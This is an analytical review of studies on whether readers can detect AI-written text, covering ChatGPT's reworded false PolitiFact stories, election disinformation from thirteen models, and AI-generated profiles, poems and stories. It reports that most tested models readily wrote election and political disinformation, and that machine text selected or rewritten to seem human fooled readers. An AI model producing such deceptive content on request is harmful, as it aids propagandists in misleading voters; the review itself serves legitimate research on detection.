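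Of these later studies, only *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected judgments of both truth and authorship. It used news fragments by seven models, up to GPT-4o. Participants correctly judged 65.8% of the true machine texts to be true and 75.1% of the false ones to be false, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They were also more likely to recognise a text as machine-written if it was false (58.6%) than if it was true (44.6%). GPT-3's tweets showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with readers recognising 40% of the false ones and 34% of the true ones as machine-written.

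These figures need caution because Loth and colleagues cite the same dataset as in their earlier study, which contained very little human text, but report 504 participants instead of 1,054. They also give no separate truth scores for human-written fragments, so their results cannot show whether readers judge machine text better or worse than human text. Neither this study nor the experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-4o repeated the full comparison of true and false texts from both sources, so they leave open whether newer models' falsehoods are harder to tell from true text than people's falsehoods.

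## ChatGPT's versions of known false news

In the survey of GPT-3's tweets, the human and machine texts made different claims, so readers may have been reacting to the claims as well as the writing. Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, tried to keep the claims the same by having ChatGPT reword false political stories written by people. They counted how often readers recognized each version as false, and concluded that machine-written misinformation can be harder for people to detect than human-written misinformation with the same meaning.

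The originals came from a collection of 270 false stories built around the fact-checking site PolitiFact. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, reworked them in three ways. For a paraphrase, it restated the story without changing the content. For a rewrite, it also had to make the story more convincing and give it a sober tone. For an expansion, it saw only the opening and wrote a new article around it.

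ChatGPT also wrote four kinds of article that did not start from a false story. It turned true stories into false ones, wrote falsehoods on assigned subjects, wrote falsehoods of its own choosing, and wrote ordinary news on an open request. The open request didn't mention falsehood, but ChatGPT still made up the details. ChatGPT refused 95 of 100 requests for a falsehood of its own choosing, but never refused to paraphrase, rewrite, expand or write ordinary news.

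Ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled every item "factual" or "nonfactual" from reading alone.

| What the raters read | Caught, on average | Lowest and highest rater |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written false stories | 40.7% | 29–56% |
| ChatGPT paraphrases | 38.4% | 30–54% |
| ChatGPT rewrites, meant to convince | 24.2% | 12–38% |
| ChatGPT expansions of a story's opening | 21.4% | 10–36% |
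| True stories that ChatGPT made false | 34.3% | 22–49% |
| Falsehoods on assigned subjects | 33.2% | 20–51% |
| Falsehoods of ChatGPT's own choosing | 21.8% | 13–44% |
| Ordinary news with invented details | 9.6% | 2–19% |

### Paraphrases, rewrites and expansions

The paraphrases come closest to isolating the effect of machine wording, because ChatGPT had to keep the content and had no instructions about tone. Raters caught them almost as often as the originals. The 2.3-percentage-point gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), and four of the ten raters caught more paraphrases than originals. With so few raters, the true gap could still be as large as six points.

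Raters caught the rewrites 16.5 percentage points less often than the originals, and only one rater caught more rewrites than originals. ChatGPT wrote both the paraphrases and the rewrites, so machine authorship alone can't explain why the rewrites fooled raters so much more often than the paraphrases did. The instruction to sound sober and convincing must have made most of the difference.

Rewriting may have changed more than the tone, though. One original claims that Barack Obama is planning a coup against his own government and that older Trump supporters will be the first to go into mass graves. The paraphrase keeps both claims but adds a few words such as "allegedly". In the rewrite, Obama "has undertaken strategic efforts which have raised concerns among certain factions", and the mass graves are a possible outcome that some people speculate about. A reader could call the statement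 about Obama factual without believing in any coup. If many rewrites were like this, raters caught fewer of them partly because they contained less false information.

Chen and Shu checked whether the machine versions kept the original content by converting each text into numbers that represent its meaning and plotting the results. The machine versions mostly overlapped with the originals. Such a plot can show that two sets of texts cover the same subjects, but it is too coarse to show whether each false claim kept its full strength.

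The expansions share even less with the originals. ChatGPT was given only the opening, so it had to write the rest of the article and could not repeat any wild claims that came later. The opening lines of its expansion of the Obama story don't mention mass graves. But the expansion begins with "BREAKING NEWS" and calls the revelation startling, so if articles like this one fooled raters, it wasn't because of a calm tone. The news-report format and added detail are more likely explanations.

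The study also had no human rewrites to compare with ChatGPT's. A competent editor given the same instructions would probably also have removed the shouting and softened the least believable claims. The experiment therefore shows only that ChatGPT's rewrites were more convincing than the originals, not that ChatGPT is better than a person at making a falsehood convincing. Its main advantage for a propagandist may be that it does this editing in seconds.

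Raters also did not compare two versions of the same story, because the researchers apparently avoided repetition by drawing different stories for each group. They used 100 stories for the originals and 50 for each kind of reworked text. Their significance test accounts for differences among raters but not for luck in the choice of stories. The gap for rewrites is probably too large to be luck, since it would be about twice its standard error even if each story had fooled either all ten raters or none.

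### Only false stories

None of the items the raters saw was true. Chen and Shu state that their machine-written collection contains no factual news, and they chose only false stories for the human-written group.

The low scores may therefore reflect a tendency to answer "factual" as much as an inability to recognise falsehood. Random guessing would have caught half the items, but the raters caught only 40.7% of even the human-written ones. Differences between raters were consistent too, and the rater who caught the most human-written stories (56%) also scored highest on five of the seven kinds of machine text and second highest on the other two. This person may have been good at the task or simply quick to say "nonfactual", and the test would have needed true stories to distinguish these explanations.

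A general leaning can't explain the gap between originals and rewrites, because the same people judged both in a shuffled order. Rewriting made false stories look more factual, by about 0.46 standard deviations under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, compared with 0.06 for paraphrasing. But a sober rewrite might also make true stories look more factual, as GPT-3's style seems to have done for true tweets. If the shift were the same size, readers would still tell true from false as well as before.

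The raters may not have read very carefully. Each had to label about 650 items, which at 300 words an item is nearly 200,000 words of news. They caught only about a fifth of the falsehoods that ChatGPT chose itself, although the published examples are fairly obvious. One recommends eating only fast food, claims that its preservatives strengthen the immune system, and ends with a notice that the piece is purely for entertainment. Few attentive readers seem likely to call that factual.

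Fatigue could have contributed. Loth and colleagues found that participants improved over their first 15 to 20 judgments but became less accurate after about 30, as they increasingly answered "fake". A related paper, *Industrialized Deception* (2026), reports that prolonged exposure reduced detection of fakes by 10.2 percentage points. The two findings are hard to reconcile, since people who answer "fake" more often should catch more fakes. Shuffling the items should have spread any fatigue evenly across the different kinds of text, so it would affect overall scores more than the differences between kinds.

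The ban on looking things up probably matters more for the gaps. A reader can quickly find PolitiFact's verdict on a well-known rumour by searching, whether they have read the original, a paraphrase or a rewrite. With a search engine, readers might have recognised most of the stories in all three groups as false, unless a rewrite was too vague to search for.

### Invented details in ordinary news

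Raters did worst on ChatGPT's ordinary news. For one article, ChatGPT invented a three-year study by the Garden Research Institute, with over 2,000 participants, which found that gardening improves mental health. According to the article, more than 81% of participants felt less anxious and depressed. ChatGPT also invented a quotation from the lead researcher, Dr Emily Stevens.

A reader with no search engine can check such a story against what she knows, look for contradictions, or ask whether it sounds sensible. None of these checks helps here. She has never heard of the institute, but if she rejected stories because the names were unfamiliar, she would have to reject most true science news too. The figures are consistent with each other, the main message is plausible, and the tone is calm. The article could have been the same word for word if the study had existed and the figure had been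 correct.

Better reading skills would therefore not have helped much. GPT-4, given the same task, caught only 10% of these articles. The repeated use of the name Emily might be a clue, but only to someone who reads several articles. Another of ChatGPT's stories, about quantum computers and new drugs, credits its breakthrough to a Dr Emily Johnson.

The 9.6% figure has problems. The researchers counted all 100 articles as false, so they marked raters wrong for calling the gardening story factual, even though gardening does seem to be good for people. The comparison with the 40.7% for human-written stories is also very loose, because it compares pleasant science news with partisan rumours. Raters probably wouldn't have been very suspicious of an accurate article about gardening either.

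For the same reason, the figure may roughly indicate how often these raters would have rejected true news. If they had rejected 9.6% of true stories, d′ would be about 1.1 for the human-written falsehoods, 1.0 for the paraphrases, 0.6 for the rewrites and 0.5 for the expansions. The raters would then have had some skill even with the most convincing versions. But true political news may arouse more suspicion than news about gardening. If they had rejected 24% of the true stories, their d′ for the rewrites would have been about zero.

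### GPT-4's less believable falsehoods

Chen and Shu's main result conflicts with that of Bashardoust and colleagues, whose participants believed GPT-4's false statements about COVID-19 less often than human-written ones. Bashardoust and colleagues also included no true items, but they screened their readers much more carefully. Of 3,610 people recruited, only 1,185 passed the attention tests and finished the survey. The researchers then excluded nearly 200 of these, mostly because they admitted answering at random or searching online.

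In Chen and Shu's main comparisons, ChatGPT only had to present a falsehood that was already in circulation, whereas in the other study GPT-4 had to invent one. A model could easily be better at the first task than at the second.

That can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT also chose its own falsehoods in one of Chen and Shu's groups, and raters accepted 78% of them. Length probably matters too. ChatGPT's article on boiled garlic water as a cure for COVID-19 is long enough to mention allicin, a real compound in garlic, and describe how it supposedly attacks the virus in the throat. GPT-4's statements were single sentences, such as the claim that the coronavirus spreads only in cold weather or dry places, which anyone who remembers a summer outbreak can reject at once.

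The answer scales also differed. Chen and Shu's raters had to choose between two labels, while Bashardoust's participants could pick a neutral midpoint, which the researchers counted as not believing the statement. This would lower the share of believers in both groups, so it helps explain why the two studies' figures are so far apart, but not why their rankings of humans and machines differ.

Bashardoust and colleagues collected nearly 20,000 ratings, but the ratings covered only 20 statements. If a single GPT-4 statement had convinced 80% of participants instead of the average 36%, the model's average would have risen by more than four points. So although the result is strong evidence about these 20 statements, it is much weaker evidence about GPT-4's falsehoods in general.

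They also stress that 98.9% of participants fell for at least one of GPT-4's statements. This adds little, because a person with a 36.3% chance of believing each of ten unrelated statements would believe at least one of them 98.9% of the time.

### Experiments that include true news

In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) report the largest experiment to fill the gap in both studies. In May and June 2025, they surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries about news of the war in Ukraine. They collected true and false stories and had GPT-4o expand each headline into a short news item with a picture, much as ChatGPT had expanded the openings of PolitiFact's stories. Each participant rated eight items, two of each kind (true or false, human or AI), from "does not seem real at all" to "completely real", and never saw both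 versions of the same story.

In the countries that do not border Russia or Ukraine, the average ratings on the four-point scale were as follows.

| | Human version | GPT-4o version |
|---|---|---|
| True stories | 2.57 | 2.64 |
| False stories | 2.14 | 2.19 |
| Difference | 0.43 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's versions seemed slightly more real whether the story was true or false, and participants separated true from false equally well in both versions. The border countries showed the same pattern. Stefkovics and Gere say that their results to some extent reinforce the finding that AI produces more compelling disinformation. Because the effect also appeared in true stories, the results support a more limited conclusion, that GPT-4o made news in general slightly more believable. The researchers also write that participants could not distinguish human from AI content, but they asked participants only how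 real each item seemed, not who had written it.

GPT-4o's advantage here is tiny compared with the 19-point gap for ChatGPT's expansions. One reason may be that local experts translated every item from English, so most participants read GPT-4o's text in a human translation that may have lost some of its style. The human false stories were also probably more restrained than PolitiFact's, since the researchers had adapted some and made up others from common false narratives. The pictures complicate the comparison, because GPT-4o's versions had synthetic images and the human versions mostly had news photographs.

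Manghi's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias* reports a smaller experiment in Rome that also found no clear difference. Manghi paid 76 participants for correct answers and had each of them judge two sets of ten news items. Each set had three false items, which were human-written in the first set and came from a GPT-4 model in the second. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the sets, but if participants had detected ten percentage points fewer of the falsehoods, it would have fallen by only three points, which so small a study could easily miss. Participants had also had some practice by the time they saw the machine-written falsehoods, which always came second. Their politics had a clearer effect, as they tended to accept false news that suited their views and reject true news that didn't.

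Neither experiment warned participants that machines had written some of the items. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*, studied readers who knew they were looking for fakes. They held a competition at Penn State University in which 110 people used language models to write 252 fake stories, with prizes of up to $500 for the most persuasive. Another 84 people then each judged nine of the fakes and nine real stories without using the internet.

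These readers caught about 60% of the fakes, even though people had worked with the models to make the stories persuasive. Chen and Shu's raters caught far less of every kind of machine text, though they were different people, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But these readers also tended to call stories fake, which the researchers attribute partly to the warning. GPT-4o recognised 68% more of the real stories than the readers did, so they can't have recognised more than about 60%. They therefore rejected at least about 40% of the real news, which, combined with the 60% of fakes they caught, corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5 at most.

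## Election disinformation from thirteen models, and whether larger models fool more readers

Most experiments of this kind test one or two language models, which is too few to show whether text from larger or newer models is harder for readers to recognise. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, made a wider comparison. OpenAI had built the model in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and trained them all in much the same way, so any difference in how well readers recognised their text should mostly reflect size.

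The researchers had the models write articles of about 200 words to go with 25 headlines and subheadings from the news site newser.com. For each model, about 80 Americans read a mixture of machine-written and real articles and said whether a person or a machine had written each one. Excluding "I don't know" answers, readers were right 76% of the time with the smallest model and 52% with the largest, barely above chance.

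Accuracy stayed between 60% and 68% for the next five sizes, up to 6.7 billion parameters, then fell to 55% at 13 billion. Readers were right 86% of the time with a deliberately bad model, so inattention can't explain the low scores. They also spent longer on articles by the larger models and still did worse.

Earlier research had found that people recognise machine text better when they read more of it, so the researchers also tried longer articles. The largest model wrote pieces of about 500 words to match 12 Reuters stories, and readers' accuracy was again 52%. The researchers did not test the smaller models at this length, so the decline in accuracy with model size was shown only for the short articles.

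Readers had the most trouble with a GPT-3 article about a split in the United Methodist Church, which only 12% of those who gave an answer recognised as machine-written. The article claims that a tenth of the members left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. In fact, that church merged with the Methodists that year. The paper lists factual errors among the signs of machine writing, but only a reader who knows some Methodist history would notice this one.

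Other researchers found similar results. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, untrained readers could not tell GPT-3's stories, news and recipes from human ones, and brief training raised their accuracy to 55% at most. *Real or Fake Text?* (2022) reports that in earlier work, readers reached 62% accuracy with the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's readers also scored 62% with the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

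### Thirteen models and two false stories

In 2024, Williams and colleagues, mostly at the Alan Turing Institute in London, compared 13 models that differed in much more than size. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* covers models from GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 3. Each of the 2,340 participants, all living in the UK, took part in one of three experiments. Two were about a member of parliament accused of misusing campaign funds, with posts by invented left-wing users in one and right-wing users in the other. The third was about a false claim that the voting date had changed in Vauxhall, a part of London, and included only Londoners.

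Each story came with four kinds of text: the opening two sentences of a news article, the biography of a fake Twitter account, a tweet complaining about the news, and a reply agreeing with such a tweet. Every model wrote 15 versions of each kind, and so did a team of human researchers. Each participant saw 120 texts, half by one model and half by humans, and labelled each as human or AI. Participants were told beforehand that the content was false, so the experiments measured whether they could tell who wrote a text, not whether they could tell if it was true.

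A separate test checked whether the models would comply with 2,200 requests for election disinformation. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro explicitly refused more than a tenth of the requests about either voting or members of parliament.

Williams and colleagues define a model's humanness as the percentage of times readers labelled its texts "human". Llama 3 scored highest with 62%, followed by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro with 59%. On average, both scored higher than the human writers whose texts appeared beside theirs. Nine of the 13 models scored above 50%, which the researchers take as a sign that readers could not distinguish those models' texts from human writing.

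That doesn't follow from humanness alone, which is 100% minus the hit rate for machine text. If readers labelled 55% of a model's texts and 80% of the human texts as human, the model would pass the 50% mark, but readers could still tell the two apart to some extent, with a d′ of about 0.7. The comparison with the human texts is more informative than the 50% mark.

The table compares all 13 models by the odds that a reader would label their text as human-written, relative to GPT-2. The estimates adjust for the kind of text, the reader's age, gender, education and politics, and how much a model's versions differed.

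| Model | Released | Parameters | Odds of "human" (GPT-2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 70 billion | 3.49 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | December 2023 | undisclosed | 3.19 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | November 2022 | undisclosed | 2.81 |
| Phi-2 | December 2023 | 2 billion | 2.49 |
| Mistral | September 2023 | 7 billion | 2.47 |
| Gemma | February 2024 | 7 billion | 2.30 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | undisclosed | 2.22 |
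| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | undisclosed | 2.17 |
| Flan-T5 | October 2022 | 2.85 billion | 2.11 |
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 2.72 billion | 1.58 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 13 billion | 1.32 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1 |
| T5 | October 2019 | 2.85 billion | 0.37 |

Readers could recognise the weakest models' output because it was nonsense. When the researchers asked for a tweet about the Vauxhall date, GPT-2 wrote about an election in Pennsylvania. Llama 2 ranks low because it sometimes refused to write as a right-wing user, and the researchers showed readers the refusals, which were easy to recognise. It came third in the left-wing experiment, where it never refused.

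The kind of text mattered less than the model. Eleven of the 13 models did best with the tweets or the replies, but the news openings produced the most cases in which a model outscored the human writers, so readers must have doubted the human ones too. The researchers point out that news has a fixed, polished style. A person who follows it closely may sound like a machine.

Average humanness was 53% in the left-wing experiment, 48% in the right-wing one and 44% in the one about Vauxhall, where Llama 3 and Gemini no longer outscored people. Local knowledge may have helped the human writers there. One of their tweets addresses "#VauxhallConservatives" and warns against giving "labour liars" a chance. But the Vauxhall experiment also used a different story and different participants, so the cause is uncertain.

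Williams and colleagues also estimate that ten articles a day would cost a propagandist about $4,500 a month from a commercial supplier and $0.30 a month from Gemini. But the supplier's articles are at least 500 words long, and participants judged only two-sentence openings.

### How a machine can seem more human than a person

A model can score above the human writers on humanness because humanness measures readers' guesses about who wrote a text, and those guesses can be systematically wrong.

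Suppose a reader expects about half the texts to be human and labels half of them that way. If she calls 62% of Llama 3's texts human, she can call only 38% of the human texts human. She is then right 38% of the time, and d′ is about −0.6. A score this far below chance means that she responds to some difference between the texts but attributes it to the wrong author, as people do when they rely on mistaken cues. She would do better by reversing all her answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had already noted that accuracy could fall below 50% if a model consistently wrote more impressive articles than people.

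The comparison between models supports this explanation. Everyone in an experiment saw the same 60 human texts, but readers were less likely to call them human when the machine texts shown alongside them were more convincing (a correlation of −0.92). The difference must therefore have come from the machine texts. Williams and colleagues suggest that good machine text may undermine trust in real people's writing. They also acknowledge that participants probably expected an even split between human and machine texts, which would produce the same pattern. People scrolling through a real feed have no such expectation, so the loss of trust may be smaller there.

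The human writers were also only posing as partisans. They were researchers writing 15 versions of the same complaint, and a real Vauxhall Conservative with a grievance might have sounded more authentic. Llama 3 and Gemini therefore beat other imitations, although paid propagandists do much the same job as those researchers.

Eight of the 13 models outscored the human writers on at least one kind of text in each of the two experiments about the member of parliament. With 13 models and four kinds of text, some of those wins could be luck. The overall lead of Llama 3 and Gemini is more reliable because it draws on all the texts and about 180 participants per model.

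### Small models against GPT-4o

Phi-2 ranked above GPT-4, which suggests that a propagandist may not need a large model. Loth and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Can Humans Tell?* from 2,318 judgments. Readers rated the source of each text on a slider from 0 to 1, and the averages for six models fell between 0.44 and 0.55. The differences between models were not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The researchers conclude that readers rated text from models with 7 billion parameters no differently from GPT-4o's, and that detection fails whichever model writes the text.

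A score of 0.5 is the middle of the slider, not chance level as the paper describes it. Participants could give machine text an average of 0.5 and still detect it very well if they gave human text an average of 0.9. The study's weak point is its shortage of human text. Human fragments made up 2% of the collection, and if participants saw them in that proportion, only about 46 judgments were of human writing. The average for human text would then be uncertain by about ±0.09, nearly as much as the whole spread between the six models. The published effect size and test result would fit several hundred judgments of human text, but that would require participants to have seen human fragments far more often than 2% of the time.

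The degrees of freedom for the comparison between models depend on the number of observations and imply 2,355 judgments of machine text, more than the paper reports for machine and human text together. The later *Interrupting the Chain*, by Loth and colleagues, lists judgment counts for six models that total exactly 2,355. That list includes Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, instead of GPT-4, so the earlier paper may have compared a different set of models from the one it names.

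The later figures also cast doubt on the claim that the models did not differ. In them, GPT-3.5 scores 0.463 and Gemma 0.545, where a higher score means more machine-like, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. Running the usual test on the later averages and intervals gives a p-value of about 0.004 instead of 0.09. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the test treats several judgments by one person as independent. Still, a reader of both papers can't safely conclude that all the models were equally hard to recognise.

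*Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) analysed earlier data from the same platform and found a large difference between models. Across 918 judgments from 154 participants, GPT-4 was the most human-like model with a score of 0.20, and the next scored 0.44, a difference the researchers called a "humanness gap". The gap had disappeared by the time of *Can Humans Tell?*, so it may have come from a small number of GPT-4 fragments. GPT-3.5's ranking also changed, from second most machine-like of seven models in the early data to most human-like of six in the latest. Because the rankings are so unstable, the project can't establish whether model size matters, but it gives no sign that GPT-4o is much harder to recognise than the small models.

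### Do readers tire?

*Interrupting the Chain* gives more detailed numbers for the decline in accuracy that Loth and colleagues attribute to fatigue. Accuracy at recognising false news fell from 71.2% in the first ten responses to 60.9% in responses 21 to 30, while accuracy at recognising AI authorship stayed at about 56%. In this account, the decline begins well before the thirtieth fragment.

Fatigue could plausibly explain the fall in accuracy, but so could a change in who was responding. In *Can Humans Tell?*, half the participants stopped after 12 fragments or fewer, and about three-quarters had stopped by the 22nd, so the later responses come mostly from the minority who kept going. If those people were worse at recognising false news from the start, average accuracy would fall even if nobody got tired. The researchers call the trend exploratory and leave a test that accounts for dropouts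 to future work.

Participants may also have sped up as they went along. Those who took more than 34 seconds over a fragment judged its truth correctly 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for faster answers. They also identified authorship correctly more often, 56.4% of the time compared with 47.8%. But if haste were the explanation, accuracy on authorship should have fallen as well. Slower answers may also come from more careful people, so making everyone wait would not necessarily raise accuracy.

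If the fatigue is real, long experiments such as Williams's, with 120 texts per person, may understate what a fresh reader can do.

### Whether size still matters

Among OpenAI's eight models, which were built alike, the larger ones wrote text that was harder to recognise as AI-generated. The 13 models in the election study differed in more than size, and the effect of size is hard to find among them. Llama 3, the largest model of known size, scored highest, but it was also the newest. Phi-2, with 2 billion parameters, scored slightly above GPT-4 in 2024. In 2020, readers could recognise text from OpenAI's model with 2.7 billion parameters somewhat better than chance.

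Better training probably explains most of that progress. T5 and Flan-T5 are the same size, but Flan-T5 had extra training in following instructions, and its odds of passing for human were nearly six times as high. Newer models generally scored higher, with a correlation of −0.82 between a model's age and its humanness. The four models with the lowest odds were the three oldest and Llama 2, which refused some requests. The trend is weaker among the rest, where the GPT-3.5 of November 2022 ranks above most later models, including GPT-4.

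Scores may also level off because of the test. Once readers do no better than guessing, a better model can't lower their accuracy further unless it leads them into systematic errors. Two-sentence articles and tweets leave little room for a weaker model to contradict itself or drift off topic, so equal scores don't prove that the models write equally well. Whole essays or long conversations might still reveal differences between them.

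Software that looks for statistical traces avoids this limit, but larger models have little advantage against it either. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), classifiers recognised AI replies on social media with 70–80% accuracy, and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was no harder to recognise than much smaller models. Training models to follow instructions made their replies easier to recognise, the opposite of its apparent effect on T5. Perhaps such training helps a model that struggles to write a coherent tweet but gives an already fluent one a uniform style. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared the grammar and vocabulary of seven openly available models with human writing and also found that size did not determine how similar they were. Neither study measured what human readers notice.

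The models in the election study and in Loth's project all date from mid-2024 or earlier. Some human tests have been published since, but they may not have used newer models. In one that Ramos reviewed, university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts, while 19 annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) averaged 87.6% across nine languages. These scores depend too heavily on the readers and the texts to show a trend between generations of models. To test for one, researchers would have to show similar readers old and new models' answers to the same prompts.

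AI systems have recently become much better at identifying AI writing. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a person or an AI had supplied a text's ideas, and which had written its prose. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, got both answers right 27% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible combinations. GPT-5.2, from 2025, got both right 59% of the time, and the best models of 2026 reached 91%. Across 61 models, accuracy correlated strongly with general capability (0.94). The texts therefore still contain signs of their author, even if most human readers miss them.

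## Profiles, poems and short stories: the cues readers use

Readers may fail to recognize machine writing because it shows few signs or because they look for the wrong ones. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) ran six experiments with 4,600 participants to find out which, reported in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. They used short self-descriptions from dating sites, Airbnb and Guru, a site where companies hire freelancers. Strangers use such texts to decide whom to meet, stay with or hire.

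### Dating, lodging and job profiles

The researchers collected tens of thousands of real profiles from each kind of site and gave language models extra training on them. They used GPT-2 for the Airbnb host profiles and a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters for the other two kinds. In the three main experiments, participants knew that AI had written some of the profiles. Each participant read 12 or 16 profiles, half of them AI-generated, and rated them on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". The researchers counted the middle answer, "not sure", as suspicion that AI had written the profile.

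Participants were right 50–52% of the time. In the dating experiment, half of them could earn a $3 bonus for getting at least 9 of 12 profiles right, but they did no better than the rest. In the job experiment, half were told after each answer whether it was correct. They did no better either, though they had only 12 short profiles to learn from.

Participants did, however, agree with one another slightly more often than they would by chance, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With so many judgments, even this little agreement is very unlikely to be luck (p < 0.0001). Since their answers had almost nothing to do with the real author, they must have shared some mistaken ideas about how machines write.

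Many participants said that details about family and life experience, the use of "I" and "we", or a warm tone had convinced them that a person was writing. Some took grammatical errors as a sign of a poor AI, while others took them as a sign of a fallible human.

### Testing the cues

People are often wrong about why they made a judgment, so the researchers also tested the cues directly. They measured about 180 features of the profiles, mostly with software, and paid another 1,300 people to mark profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They then used some of these features to predict whether participants would suspect that AI had written a profile and whether it actually had.

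| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers suspected AI | Odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Rare pairs of words | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Contractions, such as "I'm" | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 |

A figure above 1 means that the feature raised the odds, and one below 1 means that it lowered them. Readers were right to be suspicious of nonsense and repetition. In one Airbnb profile generated by GPT-2, for example, the host loved Vermont for "the snow that we get to ski during the summer". But readers were wrong about grammar, long words and rare pairs of words, which pointed to a human author. Language models favour probable continuations, so an unusual pair of words is more likely to come from a person.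 Pronouns and family words didn't help, presumably because the models were trained on real profiles that used both often.

Jakesch and colleagues argue that participants could have reached 58.8% accuracy by relying only on nonsense and repetition. That figure comes from a rule that classified a profile as machine-written if at least one labeller had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive. But two or three people labelled each profile, so the rule drew on several opinions. The rates at which individual labellers marked each kind of profile imply that one person using the rule alone would have been right about 55% of the time. Readers did rely on poor cues, but there were also few useful cues in these short texts.

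The shared cues leave much of readers' behaviour unexplained. A statistical model based on them correctly predicted whether participants would call a new profile "human" or "AI" only 57.6% of the time.

### Profiles chosen to seem human

The researchers then tested whether they could use the cues to mislead new readers. They generated many new profiles with the same models and used software trained on the earlier participants' judgments to pick the 20% that readers were most likely to think were human-written. In three further experiments, participants judged a sample of these alongside ordinary AI-generated profiles and human-written ones.

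Readers labelled the selected profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for ordinary machine profiles and 51.7% for human-written ones. For the selected and human-written profiles together, d′ is about −0.36, which means readers erred systematically, as they did with Llama 3's election texts. One selected job profile begins "I am a mother of three and a grandmother of two" and describes its writer as "very well at reading people". The second phrase is ungrammatical, but the profile has the family details and first-person voice that readers associate with a human.

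The comparison favours the machine because the researchers selected the machine profiles that seemed most human but didn't select among the real ones. Selecting real profiles in the same way would probably have raised their score too. The result shows that choosing machine text to suit readers' expectations can make it more convincing without a better model, but it doesn't show that the models wrote more like humans than humans do.

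Jakesch and colleagues suggest giving AI systems an "accent", a way of writing that people would naturally associate with a machine. The accent would help only with systems whose makers adopted it, and scammers would choose systems without it.

### Poems and mistaken preferences

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed non-experts poems by famous poets and ChatGPT imitations of them. Across 16,340 judgments, readers identified the author correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. If they had no overall bias towards either answer, this is a d′ of about −0.17, meaning they were slightly more likely to judge an AI poem human-written than a human one. According to a Nature Asia press release, the five poems readers were least likely to judge human-written were all by real poets.

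Another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities. Those who knew nothing about who wrote the poems rated ChatGPT's higher than the human-written ones, including for rhythm and beauty. But people who believed a poem was AI-generated rated it lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than those who believed it was human-written, regardless of who actually wrote it.

Porter and Machery think the two results are connected. Readers expect to prefer human poetry, but they find ChatGPT's poems easier to follow and enjoy them more, so they conclude that a human wrote them. They also mistake the difficulty of human poems for machine incoherence. In an example reported in Smithsonian Magazine, Porter said that Emily Dickinson sometimes broke her rhyme scheme on purpose, while ChatGPT's imitations of her never did. A reader who takes the broken rhyme for a mistake may well think a machine wrote the poem.

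This explanation fits the averages, but the people who rated the poems weren't the ones who judged their authorship. So the experiments don't show that an individual reader called a poem human because she liked it.

As PsyPost notes, ChatGPT was imitating the poets it was compared with, which made its poems harder to recognise. But close imitation alone can't explain why readers scored below chance.

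Readers' preferences are also weak evidence that the poems were good, because non-experts can sincerely prefer poems that a demanding critic would reject. Davis (2024) titled his paper *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, and one of ChatGPT's poems, which ends with the line "I am but a mere wail", gives some support to that judgment.

### Short stories with true and false labels

In *Bot or not* (2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University separated the effect of a story from the effect of its supposed author. They used three published stories by human writers and three stories ChatGPT wrote on similar themes. Each of 1,682 adults read one story, labeled as the work of a person or of ChatGPT. The labels were often false, so the researchers could compare ratings of the same story under each label.

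Participants rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). They also gave any story higher ratings if they thought a person had written it. The highest ratings therefore went to ChatGPT's stories with a human label.

Other research strongly supports the effect of the label. PsyPost describes 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had produced it. Changing the narrator's point of view, switching from prose to poetry, or replacing human characters with aliens or robots did not reliably reduce the penalty.

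AI labels may affect people's behavior less than their stated opinions. In an experiment by Martin Abel of Bowdoin College, 654 people gave a short story lower ratings when it was labeled as AI-written. But they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work just as much to finish it, even if they said they valued human writing more.

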